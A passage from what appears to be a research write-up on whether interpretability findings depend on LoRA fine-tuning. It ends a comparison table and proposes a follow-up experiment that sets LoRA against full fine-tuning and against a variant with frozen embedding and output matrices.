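| Alderete and colleagues, decoder with reasons | Yes | Yes, on the main test | One preset rate for each method |

Only the encoder comparison with tuned rates matches all three, and it measured classification, not weights or activations. To test whether an interpretability result depends on LoRA, researchers could add full fine-tuning to the medical-advice experiment outlined in the last section and apply the same tools to both sets of models. A third set, with full fine-tuning inside the transformer layers but frozen embedding and output matrices, would help separate the effect of the low-rank update from that of freezing those matrices.
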